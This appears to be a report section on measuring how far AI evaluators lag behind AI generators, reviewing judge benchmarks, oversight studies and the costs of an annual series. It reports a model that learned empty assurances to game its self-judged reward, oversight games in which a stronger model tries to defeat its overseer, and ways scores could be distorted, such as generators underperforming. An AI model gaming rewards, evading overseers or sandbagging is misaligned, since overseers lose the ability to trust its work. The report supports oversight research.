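A different model may not miss the same errors as the generator, but it has to be good enough to find them. In Jain's experiment on 86 problems, a stronger verifier from another model family led to three more correct answers than self-selection (a gain of 3.5 points), while a weaker one led to two fewer (a loss of 2.3 points). Both results are plausible, but differences this small could be due to chance.

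*Hard2Verify* (2025) also suggests that the relative strength of the generator and evaluator matters. It tests whether models can find faulty steps in answers to difficult, open-ended maths problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. As a checker, Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct and missed the stronger models' errors. GPT-5 was worse at spotting Gemini's errors than its own, so a model's own work is not always the hardest for it to check.

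*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct experiment on lag. The researchers trained AI judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, the weaker models were right 17–26% of the time and the stronger ones 42–50%.

Each test item consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator. The judge saw the pair twice, in both orders, and had to choose the correct answer both times, so a judge that guessed would score about 25%. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, on questions that the judges had not seen in training, for the training recipe that generally worked best:

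| Judge | Untrained: weak answers | Untrained: strong answers | Trained on weak: weak answers | Trained on weak: strong answers | Trained on strong: strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every judge did worse on the stronger generators' answers. Singh and colleagues attribute this to outdated training, but the untrained judges' scores also fell, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so stronger models' mistakes may just be harder to spot. The two smaller judges lost about as much without training as with it. Only the largest judge lost clearly more after training on weak answers.

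Outdated training still matters. Retraining on strong answers improved each judge by between 4 and 7.6 points, and brought the largest judge back to the level it had reached on the weaker generators. So evaluators can catch up if developers keep retraining them, at least across one modest step in capability.

New questions reduced accuracy even more than new generators did. The largest judge trained on strong answers got 81.3% of pairs right when it had already seen the question with other answers, and 71.1% when the question was new. A series that reused its questions could therefore overstate an evaluator's ability by about ten points. The effect of stronger generators also varies by subject. On MMLU-Pro, where knowledge matters more, accuracy fell by only about one point with the same recipe.

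Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it. They rate both sides on Elo scales and estimate how the overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in general ability. They also allow for chains in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. For a total difference of 400 points, they estimate these success rates:

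| Oversight game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The same difference in ability gives the overseer an even chance of success in one game and about one chance in ten in the others, so a single figure for how far evaluators are behind would hide this variation. The games are also a harsher test of the overseer than the maths experiments, because a model solving a maths problem isn't usually trying to fool its checker.

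AI evaluators can improve quickly when the work they judge stays the same, as Yang and colleagues' code reviewer did between February and July 2026. This is better evidence of progress than anything in the maths experiments, but it doesn't show whether evaluators are catching up with generators, because the bugs didn't get harder as the models improved.

### Twenty-five evaluators with release dates

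*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tested 25 models as evaluators and lists each model's release month. It is one of the few data sets that could be used to plot evaluator performance over time.

The test contains 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations, set in an airline, a bank, a shop and a telecoms company. Chang and colleagues made each pair by telling an AI agent to perform better in one conversation than in the other, for example by being warm in one and cold in the other. Two AI judges then had to agree that the intended winner was better, although both were among the three models that had played the agent. The evaluator scores each conversation separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, for friendliness, clarity or success at the task. It gets the pair right only if the intended winner scores higher, so a tie counts as wrong.

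Release date was not significantly related to accuracy across the 25 models (the rank correlation was 0.36). New models include small and cheap ones, so this isn't surprising. A frontier series needs only the evaluators that set records, and these did improve. The following are the record-setters among the 12 evaluators in the paper's main table. The last column is the accuracy divided by the share of pairs that were not tied:

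| Released | Evaluator | Accuracy | Tied pairs | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 70.0% | 22.8% | 91% |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 11.6% | 89% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4-nano | 79.4% | 7.8% | 86% |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.1% | 91% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 89% |

The other 13 evaluators include at least three that scored above 81%, and their release dates could change this record.

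Accuracy rose by 15 points in two years, but accuracy on untied pairs (the last column) didn't rise. Newer evaluators mostly did better because they gave the two conversations different scores more often. That helps someone who needs to rank similar work. The untied-pair measure is somewhat unfair to the newer models, though, since the pairs that a coarse scorer can separate are probably the easier ones. A better prompt might also get part of the gain from an old model. An evaluator series would have to report ties separately, or readers could mistake a change in scoring habits for a change in judgment.

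The labels also limit how high a meaningful score can be. Six people, in two panels of three, judged a sample of 150 pairs. Among the 104 that passed both filters, the panel's majority agreed with the intended label 84.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 already agrees with the labels about as often as people do, so a score of 95% might show only that an evaluator had learned how Chang and colleagues construct their pairs.

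In one comparison, the stronger generator was easier to judge. The evaluators averaged 74.9% on conversations by gpt-oss-120b and 70.5% on those by the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model probably followed the instruction to do well or badly more closely, which made the difference within each pair more obvious. A strong model's deliberately bad work differs from its real mistakes, so this result may not apply to them.

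### What the judge benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks have become common tests of evaluators. The oldest, *RewardBench* (2024), covers chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. It gives a reward model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model scores each answer and wins if the preferred one has the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. The first leader, according to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, was Starling-RM-34B. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute.)

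The institute released a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the following year. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the evaluator gets four answers, only one of them correct, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real people, to reduce contamination.

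Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new version. Several of the old leaders scored about 76%, which suggests they had scored in the mid-90s on the original, close to saturation. The best score in the paper is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialised reward model with only 8 billion parameters. It did much better on safety (96.7%) than on precise instructions (66.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored lower overall (79.5%) but higher in maths (89.8%).

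JudgeBench focuses on correctness rather than taste. Each item pairs a correct answer with a plausible but wrong one from the same model, in general knowledge, reasoning, maths or coding (*FastGuide*, 2026). GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 270 (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). When Tan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, GPT-4o judged only slightly better than chance, and the best model, o1-preview, scored about 75%.

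Both newer benchmarks were still in use in September 2026, but recent scores are hard to compare with older ones because the kind of evaluator has changed. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI judge choose what to consult before it gives a verdict, including checklists, a program that runs code and, where one exists, a reference answer. The paper reports that this beats ordinary AI judges. It may well be a better way to evaluate, but a model with a code checker is a different evaluator from the same model only reading the answers. A trend series also should not give an evaluator an answer key that it would lack in real use.

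These benchmarks also use a fixed set of generators, which is a more serious problem for a lag series. A perfect score on JudgeBench in 2026 would mean that an evaluator could reliably judge GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but it might still be very poor at judging the models of 2026. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models, but that set is fixed too.

Its labels also depend partly on AI. In the factuality set, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and people made only spot checks. An evaluator better than those two models will lose points for disagreeing with their mistakes.

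### Why an accurate evaluator can be a poor trainer

When a generator is trained on an evaluator's scores, it shifts towards whatever the evaluator overrates. An evaluator error that affects 2% of the answers on a fixed test, where the answers don't change in response to the scores, could therefore affect most of what the generator eventually writes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths problems without using the correct answers. After each solution, the same model judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "Yes" became the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as in training with an answer key.

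As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Revealing the correct answer to the evaluator in 10% of cases prevented it, and 1% was nearly enough. An evaluator with the same score on a fixed test at the start may therefore be adequate for a short training run but useless in a longer one.

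Reward-model benchmarks predict performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated very strongly (0.87) with the quality of their choices. In this task, as in RewardBench 2, the answers are fixed before the evaluator sees them.

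They then used 17 reward models to train a generator. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained it about equally well. Some top scorers gave little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the generator or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse training results.

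The most detailed study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). It compares two kinds of judge for short stories, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that reasons first. At every size tested, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 126 Elo points when each writer was at its best.

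During its own training, one reasoning judge's accuracy also rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between two saved versions, but the earlier version was more useful for training other models.

To decide which writer was better, Raychev and colleagues used a larger AI judge that had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. That judge also gives immediate verdicts, so it may share the preferences of the other immediate judges. In one comparison, 94% of the stories by the supposedly better writer began with the same line, which most human readers would probably count against that writer.

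Raychev and colleagues also had a different AI judge compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the eight settings. Based on the Elo differences in those settings, the writers trained by immediate judges should have won about 69% and 82% of the comparisons, but they won 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). The second judge is no more authoritative than the first, but the result suggests that much of the advantage depends on the choice of reference judge. The study is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't determine how useful it will be in training, but much weaker evidence that immediate judges are better trainers.

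More encouragingly for developers, larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Developers who can use evaluators larger than their generators therefore have some room to compensate if evaluation lags behind generation.

### People, with and without AI help

The evidence on human review is more realistic but harder to interpret. In 2025, METR compared automated scoring with *holistic* scoring, in which people judge whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. None of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was ready to merge, because they lacked tests or documentation or the code was poor. METR estimated that fixing each one would take 20 to 30 minutes, around a third of the time an experienced developer would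 need for the whole task.

In METR's later study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated evaluation, a smaller but still large discrepancy. In both studies, the automated evaluator missed problems that people could see. People are therefore better evaluators of this kind of work, though they take far longer. A sample of 18 tasks is too small to give a precise rate.

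A study by He and colleagues of 802 developers at one firm seems to suggest the opposite. Output doubled and AI took over much of the reviewing, but the firm did not reverse a larger share of changes.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a reversal is a much cruder measure of quality than a reviewer's judgment. Firms reverse a change when it breaks something people notice, and rarely because of thin documentation or awkward code, which were among METR's main complaints. The 802-developer study also can't separate the effect of AI review from the effect of better AI-written code, since both changed at once.

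Neither METR nor He and colleagues had the same reviewers check faulty work with and without AI help. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an assisted reviewer combines human and AI strengths or just approves what the AI approves. In He and colleagues' data, people left fewer written comments as AI review spread, which is consistent with either explanation. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because companies and regulators will probably rely most on evaluators who have AI help.

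### Which experiments could become annual

Some of these measurements would be easy to repeat, while others depended on circumstances that won't recur:

| Measurement | Repeatable each year? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection on maths problems (Jain) | Yes, with harder problems | AIME has only 30 new problems a year, and leading models solve most of them |
| Old judges on newer generators (Singh and colleagues) | Yes | Requires new questions with known answers |
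| Evaluators of service conversations (Chang and colleagues) | Yes, cheaply | People must check the new labels |
| RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench | Yes, for new evaluators | The answers come from old generators |
| Oversight games (Engels and colleagues) | Probably | The games must stay hard, and the ability scale must stay fixed |
| Judges as trainers (Raychev and colleagues) | Only on a small scale | Many training runs, and no trusted reference for quality |
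| Holistic review of code (METR) | Yes, in small samples | Expert time |
| The 802-developer study (He and colleagues) | No | The change at the firm happened once |

The conversation test is the most practical starting point. Chang and colleagues spent $23.63 to make their 1,000 pairs and released the code, so a publisher could add pairs from new agents every year and keep some old ones for comparison. At 80% accuracy, a test of this size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Jain's test, with 86 problems, has a margin of about 10 points, which is too wide to detect a normal year's progress.

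*OSReward* (2026) offers another design for an annual test. It gives 27 AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the same instructions and has them judge from recordings whether an agent succeeded at a computer task. The publisher could easily run next year's judges on the same recordings, but would also need recordings of next year's agents to measure whether the judges are keeping up.

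The shelf-life experiment comes closest to what a lag series needs because it varies the generator while holding the questions constant. Training the judges is expensive, but a publisher could skip it by testing existing evaluators on each year's new answers. The publisher would have to include some of last year's evaluators. If those evaluators did worse on the new answers than on the old ones, that would show the generators' errors had become harder to detect. Evaluation would have improved if the new evaluators beat last year's on the same answers.

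Davidson and colleagues' experiment would also be easy to repeat, since anyone can invent another 150 facts. But it measures how models acquire knowledge during training, so repeating it every year would show little about whether the best evaluators can judge the best generators.

The 802-developer study can't be repeated in the same form because the firm has already adopted AI and has no second "before" period. The firm could still publish, every year, the number of changes, the share that people review and the share it reverses. Those figures would be more useful if the firm also picked some approved changes at random and paid experts to look for defects nobody had noticed.

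## Running a lag series for years

A lag series needs two curves, one dating evaluators' progress and one dating generators' progress on the same tasks. Repeating an evaluator test every year would produce only the first. The publisher must produce both and keep them comparable as models are retired and tests saturate.

### What goes into the calculation

Calculating a lag requires tasks of graded difficulty, dates for generators and evaluators, a correct verdict on every piece of work, and a fixed standard of reliability for each side.

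Human working time is the usual measure of difficulty, but it depends heavily on who does the work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same issues. Switching from timing contractors to timing maintainers would therefore cut every horizon by a factor of 5 to 18, though the lag between generation and evaluation would remain if both were measured on the same tasks.

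A reviewer working with AI help has no release date as an AI model does, so the publisher could use the month of the test instead and record which tools the reviewer had.

The reliability standards could be 50% success for generators and 80% accuracy for evaluators, on both good and bad work and within a set budget. The exact figures matter less than keeping them fixed. In METR's original data, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, though both doubled about every 205 days. If a stricter standard shortened evaluators' horizons by the same factor, and generators doubled every four months, the change in standard alone would add 8 to 10 months to the lag.

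Overseers would often want a much higher standard, such as 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Generators and evaluators both start with a horizon of two hours. The generators' horizon doubles every four months and the evaluators' every six.

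| Month | Generators' horizon | Evaluators' horizon | When generators reached the evaluators' level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | Month 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 hours | 8 hours | Month 8 | 4 months |
| 24 | 128 hours | 32 hours | Month 16 | 8 months |
| 36 | 1,024 hours | 128 hours | Month 24 | 12 months |

To get a formula, call the doubling times d_G and d_E. By month t, the evaluators' horizon has doubled t/d_E times. Generators needed d_G months for each of those doublings, so they reached the same level in month t × d_G/d_E. The lag is the difference between the two dates:

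L(t) = t − t × d_G/d_E = t(1 − d_G/d_E)

Here d_G/d_E is 4/6, so L(t) = t/3 and the lag grows by one month every three months. If the doubling times were equal, the lag would stay at zero. If generators had a head start, the formula would need an extra term, d_G × log₂(g/e), where g and e are the starting horizons of generators and evaluators. Starting generators at four hours instead of two would add four months to every lag in the table.

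The formula helps explain how a lag behaves, but it forecasts poorly. METR's doubling time for generators since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. If evaluators doubled every 161 days, the lag after two years would be about four and a half months on METR's central estimate, but could range from zero to eight months across the interval. A publisher should calculate the lag from recorded dates and use the exponential curves only for illustration.

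### What a factor of two does to the lag

Suppose the evaluators' true horizon in month 12 is eight hours and the true lag is four months. If the publisher records 16 hours, the lag appears to be zero, because generators also reached 16 hours in month 12. If the publisher records four hours, the lag appears to be eight months, because generators reached that level in month 4. An error of a factor of two in either direction shifts the measured lag by one generator doubling time.

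Overestimating the evaluators' horizon by a factor of k shortens the estimated lag by d_G × log₂ k, where d_G is the generators' doubling time. The evaluators' doubling time doesn't appear in this formula because the generators' curve converts hours of difficulty into months.

Errors of several months are normal in lag estimates. In version 1.1 of its series, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If an evaluator's horizon had the same relative uncertainty and generators' horizons doubled every 131 days, the true lag could be five months shorter or four months longer than the central estimate.

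The trend in the lag is easier to measure than its level. If the publisher overestimates every evaluator's horizon by the same factor, every lag is too short by the same number of months, but the year-to-year growth is still right. Similarly, METR has more confidence in its trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. A publisher might know that the lag is growing by a month every quarter before knowing whether the lag is two months or ten.

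### Lags that haven't ended

If the publisher in the worked example released a report in month 17, it could give only minimum lags for the hardest tasks:

| Difficulty | Generators reached it | Evaluators reached it | Lag in the report | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Month 0 | Month 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 8 hours | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months | 4 months |
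| 16 hours | Month 12 | Not yet | At least 5 months | 6 months |
| 32 hours | Month 16 | Not yet | At least 1 month | 8 months |

Statisticians call the last two lags *censored* because the report comes out before they end. Leaving them out makes the average lag look shorter than it is. The three completed lags average two months, but all five will average four once the last two end.

A better headline figure is the age of the generator capability that evaluators can now match. In month 17, evaluators can judge tasks that take about 14 hours, which generators first managed in month 11, so the age is between five and six months. The publisher can calculate this figure on any date without waiting for a lag to end. If evaluators stop improving, the figure rises by one month each month.

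The age doesn't change with generators' later progress. If they went from 32 hours to 500 hours in month 17, the age would stay the same, so the publisher should print the unfinished lags next to it.

### Ground truth beyond expert opinion

Experts can decide whether work is correct, but they sometimes disagree, and AI evaluators may eventually become better than the experts who mark them. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, had experts compare AI work with human work. Other experts then reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings.

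A publisher needs some verdicts that don't depend on opinion, and there are several ways to get them.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The evaluator would judge an ordinary written proof, and the publisher would use the formal version as the answer key. This key is very reliable as long as the two versions match, but the program can't check whether the formal statement is what the author meant to prove. This method also limits the series to work that people can specify exactly. Evaluators probably judge that kind of work best, so the measured lag would be too short.

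The publisher can plant errors in work that seems correct. This takes little time, even when the work itself took 40 hours. But people plant the kinds of errors they can think of, which are probably easier to find than the ones a strong generator makes by accident. The original work may also contain real errors, and an evaluator would lose a point for correctly finding one.

*AgentHorizon* (2026) pairs recordings of people completing computer tasks with closely related instructions that the recorded work doesn't quite satisfy. Eleven AI judges struggled to notice the mismatch, and giving them tools didn't consistently help. Because this method changes only the instructions, the work shows no trace of tampering. But the recordings show people, so the test wouldn't get harder as generators improved unless the publisher added recordings of new agents.

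Some AI outputs can be judged later by their outcomes, as when a bug surfaces or a predicted event happens. *FutureSim* (2026) shortens the wait by replaying past world events to AI agents. The publisher then has to make sure the model's training data doesn't include the outcome. Real outcomes are the most realistic source of ground truth, but they include only the faults somebody noticed. They also involve luck, since a careful forecast can turn out wrong.

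Automatic checks are cheap to run but make mistakes. *SCALECUA* (2026) found that automatic checks of computer tasks agreed with expert labels in 82.5% of 160 cases. Suppose the experts were right and the checks' mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time would then agree with the checks only 76% of the time (0.9 × 0.825 + 0.1 × 0.175). It would appear to fail an 80% standard that it actually meets, and the published lag would keep growing. The publisher could correct for this by having experts audit a random sample of the checks.

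No single source is good enough, so a publisher should use at least two and report a lag for each. If evaluators were three months behind on planted errors and nine months behind on bugs that surfaced later, a six-month average would hide the more worrying nine-month lag.

### Replacing tasks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A lag series has to keep each task in use for longer than an ordinary benchmark does, because evaluators reach it after generators do. In the worked example, generators reach 64-hour tasks in month 20 and evaluators reach them in month 30. If a publisher released those tasks in month 21 because generators had outgrown them, it would spoil the evaluators' test.

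The publisher should also save the generators' submissions from month 20. The evaluators of month 30 could then judge the work that generators produced when they first reached that level, even if those generators no longer exist. The evaluators should judge newer submissions too, since stronger generators' errors tend to be harder to spot.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When the tasks change, the publisher has to put the old and new results on one scale. The simplest way is to run several evaluators on both versions.

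Suppose, with invented numbers, that three evaluators have horizons of 4, 6 and 8 hours on the old test and 3, 4.5 and 6 hours on the new one. Each old result is 4/3 of the new result, so the linking factor is 4/3. A fourth evaluator takes only the new test and gets 12 hours, or 16 hours on the old scale. The generators' curve from the worked example reaches 16 hours at month 12. Without the link, the publisher would look up 12 hours, get a date in month 10, and report a lag 1.7 months too long.

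Statistical offices do the same with consumer price indexes, which track the cost of a basket of goods. When the basket changes, they calculate the old and new indexes for the same period and use the ratio between them to join the two series. In an example from the International Monetary Fund's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, the old food index stands at 119.88 when the new one starts at 100, so the linking factor is about 1.199. If the new index then rises to 102, the linked index is 122.3.

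When linking price indexes, the IMF prefers a full year's overlap to a single month's, because in any one month some seasonal goods will be missing or unusually priced. Linking two tests in a lag series through a single model would be the same kind of mistake.

When METR moved to version 1.1, its time horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The factor for converting new estimates to the old scale is therefore 2.4 if based on GPT-4 and 0.64 if based on GPT-5. These factors differ by almost two doublings, so the choice of linking model could shift the series by about eight months at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

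Using more models makes the factor more stable, but an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Among the seven models for which METR published both estimates, the estimates for older and newer models moved in opposite directions, so no single factor can link the two versions. These changes nearly cancel out in the geometric mean of the new-to-old ratios, which is 0.96. A publisher could use a factor that varies with the horizon, or test both generators and evaluators on the new tasks and recalculate the lag. The second option is better, but it requires old generators that still run.

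Two tests can still measure different things after they are linked. The IMF tells statistical offices to warn users that old and new price indexes are not strictly comparable. In its worked example, the inflation rate for January 2018 is 3.5% if the office compares the new index with the old index for January 2017, and 3.2% if it uses the new index for both months.

Small errors also build up over many links. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Linking of old and new indices* describes repeating the linking step for every change of base year and rounding only at the end, so that rounding errors don't accumulate. Sampling errors accumulate however the figures are rounded. If each link in a lag series had an independent error of about 10%, five links would typically produce an error of about 24%. That is a little over a month of lag if generators double every four months.

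### Keeping old models runnable

METR's version 1.1 left out many old models, partly because companies had withdrawn them. METR had tested GPT-4-32k and o1-preview on the new tasks with its old software before OpenAI withdrew them. In the original paper, METR replaced GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with substitutes that OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, and plotted the results at the original models' release dates.

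A publisher can best protect a lag series by including several open-weight evaluators in every version and keeping copies of their weights, prompts and software. These evaluators will fall behind the frontier, so the publisher should add a recent one each year and test it on both the old and new tasks. The publisher can also run closed models on the next version's tasks before those models become unavailable, as METR did. For human evaluators, the publisher can keep their verdicts and ask some of them back.

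### Revisions

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) never revises its ordinary consumer price index, as Zadrozny notes in *Real‐Time State‐Space Method For Computing Filtered Estimates of Future Revisions*, but it does revise its chained index. The chained index accounts for how people switch between goods when prices change, and the spending data needed for this arrive late. BLS publishes a preliminary figure, revises it up to three times, and issues a final one after 10 to 12 months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index*.

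Revisions to the annual inflation rate are generally no more than 0.2 percentage points, but that is about as large as the average annual difference between the two indexes. Anyone measuring that difference should therefore wait for the final figure. In 2015, BLS switched from annual to quarterly revisions, which brought the final figures forward by 11 months on average.

A lag series would have the same problem, because some ground truth arrives late. Suppose someone finds a bug in a program that everyone had thought was correct. Evaluators that approved the program lose a point, which tends to lengthen the lag. But the generator that wrote the program also loses a success. If that generator no longer meets the 50% standard, generators reached that level later than the publisher had thought, which shortens the lag. The first estimate of the lag could therefore be too short or too long.

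The publisher could issue a preliminary lag soon after testing and a final one a year later, on dates announced in advance. It should keep every earlier release online and say whether each change came from new data, new tasks or a corrected mistake. After a few years, it could also publish the typical size of its revisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Chained Consumer Price Index* explains why revisions matter when benefits are tied to an index. Adjustments to those benefits must either wait for the final number or use a preliminary one that may change.

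### When to declare a ceiling

A lag series should set the longest horizon it will report before testing, whereas METR published its 16-hour warning only when a model had reached that level. For example, the publisher could report a horizon only if the test contained at least 20 unrelated tasks longer than that horizon, and otherwise print the limit, such as "above 8 hours". Under this rule, the limit for version 1.1 of METR's test would have been between eight and 16 hours.

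If the test can't measure evaluators above 16 hours, the publisher can write harder tasks and test the evaluators later. The same ceiling for generators does more lasting damage, because the publisher will miss the date when they reach 32 hours. When evaluators reach 32 hours years later, the publisher will have no generator date to compare with unless the old generators can still be run.

Some longer tasks already exist. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) contains 20 software tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and reports 1,300 runs by 13 combinations of agent and model. Many of the tasks require copying an existing library or product, so the original provides part of the answer key. Some of the product tasks also use an AI agent to check the interface, so an AI evaluator helps set the ground truth. Anyone running a lag series would need to check that agent's verdicts independently.

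### What it would cost

Expert time is the main expense. METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts. A METR job notice from early 2025, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At the base rate, the original study's attempts would cost about $253,000. *GDPval* puts the average cost of a 404-minute task at $361, or about $54 an hour. It bases this on median wages and says that people this experienced probably cost more. At the low end, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that having one person do each of 110 three-hour web tasks would cost $4,950, at $15 an hour.

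Checking work takes less time than producing it. In *GDPval*, experts needed 109 minutes on average to review an AI's work, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates as 27% of the time they would need to do the task themselves. The proportion could be quite different for code.

Running the models can be much cheaper. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to test one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. Long runs cost far more each. A *FutureSim* run costs about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, and the strongest closed models would cost even more.

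A small first version could cover code alone, with 25 tasks at each of four levels: one, two, four and eight hours. The publisher would save four AI submissions per task, which makes 400 pieces of work to judge. This is a rough budget at $100 an hour, assuming that half of the human attempts fail (as in METR's study), that failures take as long as successes, and that review takes 27% of the time needed to do the task:

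| Expense | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timing people on the tasks | 750 hours, plus a $50-an-hour bonus for successful attempts | $94,000 |
| Ground truth | Two experts review each submission | $81,000 |
| Human evaluators | One person reviews each submission alone and another with AI help | $81,000 |
| Generators | 10 models, 100 tasks, 6 runs each | $11,000 |
| AI evaluators | 10 evaluators, 400 submissions each | $7,000 |
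| **Total** | | **$274,000** |

If the models cost ten times as much per run, the total would be about $440,000. Neither figure includes the staff who write the tasks and maintain the tests, who could easily cost more than everything in the table. The publisher could save $81,000 by leaving out the human evaluators, but it would lose the comparison between assisted and unassisted reviewers, which existing research mostly lacks.

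Prices affect which models qualify as evaluators, as well as the budget for running the series. If evaluators have a fixed dollar limit, a fall in prices lets a better model qualify and shortens the lag, even though no model has improved. That is a gain for oversight, but the publisher should report it separately. *AstaBench* (2025) calculates the cost of every evaluation from a frozen list of prices, and a lag series could do the same. The publisher should also measure costs on the full test, since *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs reported by others or estimated from a sample can be misleading.

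The small version would be imprecise. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that 27 of 35 steps in accuracy from cheaper to more expensive agents, across seven benchmarks, were too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 submissions at each level, an evaluator's accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points, and somewhat more because several submissions share a task. If accuracy fell with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's success rate did, eight points would correspond to at least a factor of two in the horizon, or one generator doubling time. Combining the four levels might narrow the margin to two or three months, which is enough to tell a three-month lag from a one-year lag but not to detect a change of a few weeks.

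The four levels would still be useful. METR estimates that generators reached one-hour tasks around February 2025 and had passed eight-hour tasks by February 2026. If no evaluator met the standard on eight-hour tasks in December 2026, the first report could give a lag of at least ten months at that level, provided the generators' dates also held for the new tasks.

Keeping up with generators would be much more expensive. Timing people on 25 new 16-hour tasks would cost $100,000, more than the four shorter levels combined. In the worked example, the length of task that generators can complete grows from eight hours to 64 in a year, and timing people at all three new levels (16, 32 and 64 hours) would cost $700,000. No small publisher could afford that every year, so most of the long tasks would need estimated times.

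The publisher needs to run the generators on those tasks now and store the dated submissions, because the models may become unavailable. It could pay for expert reviews later, when evaluators are close to that level.

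## How participants could game the series

Anyone who can shift the date when generators or evaluators first reach a level of difficulty can change the lag. In a small series, a few percentage points on one test may be enough to shift that date.

### Who wants a short lag and who wants a long one

A developer would usually prefer a short lag, because it suggests that people can still oversee its models. This incentive would be stronger if a law attached obligations to a particular lag. A campaigner for regulation would prefer a long lag. Companies that sell evaluation tools can use a long lag to persuade customers that they need help, but each company also wants its own evaluator to score well, which shortens the lag.

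| Distortion | Effect on the lag | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators score too high | Shorter | Developers, and the companies selling those evaluators |
| Generators score too low | Shorter | Developers that want their models to seem easy to oversee |
| Generators score too high | Longer | Developers advertising a new model |
| Evaluators score too low | Longer | Campaigners for regulation, and sellers of rival evaluators |

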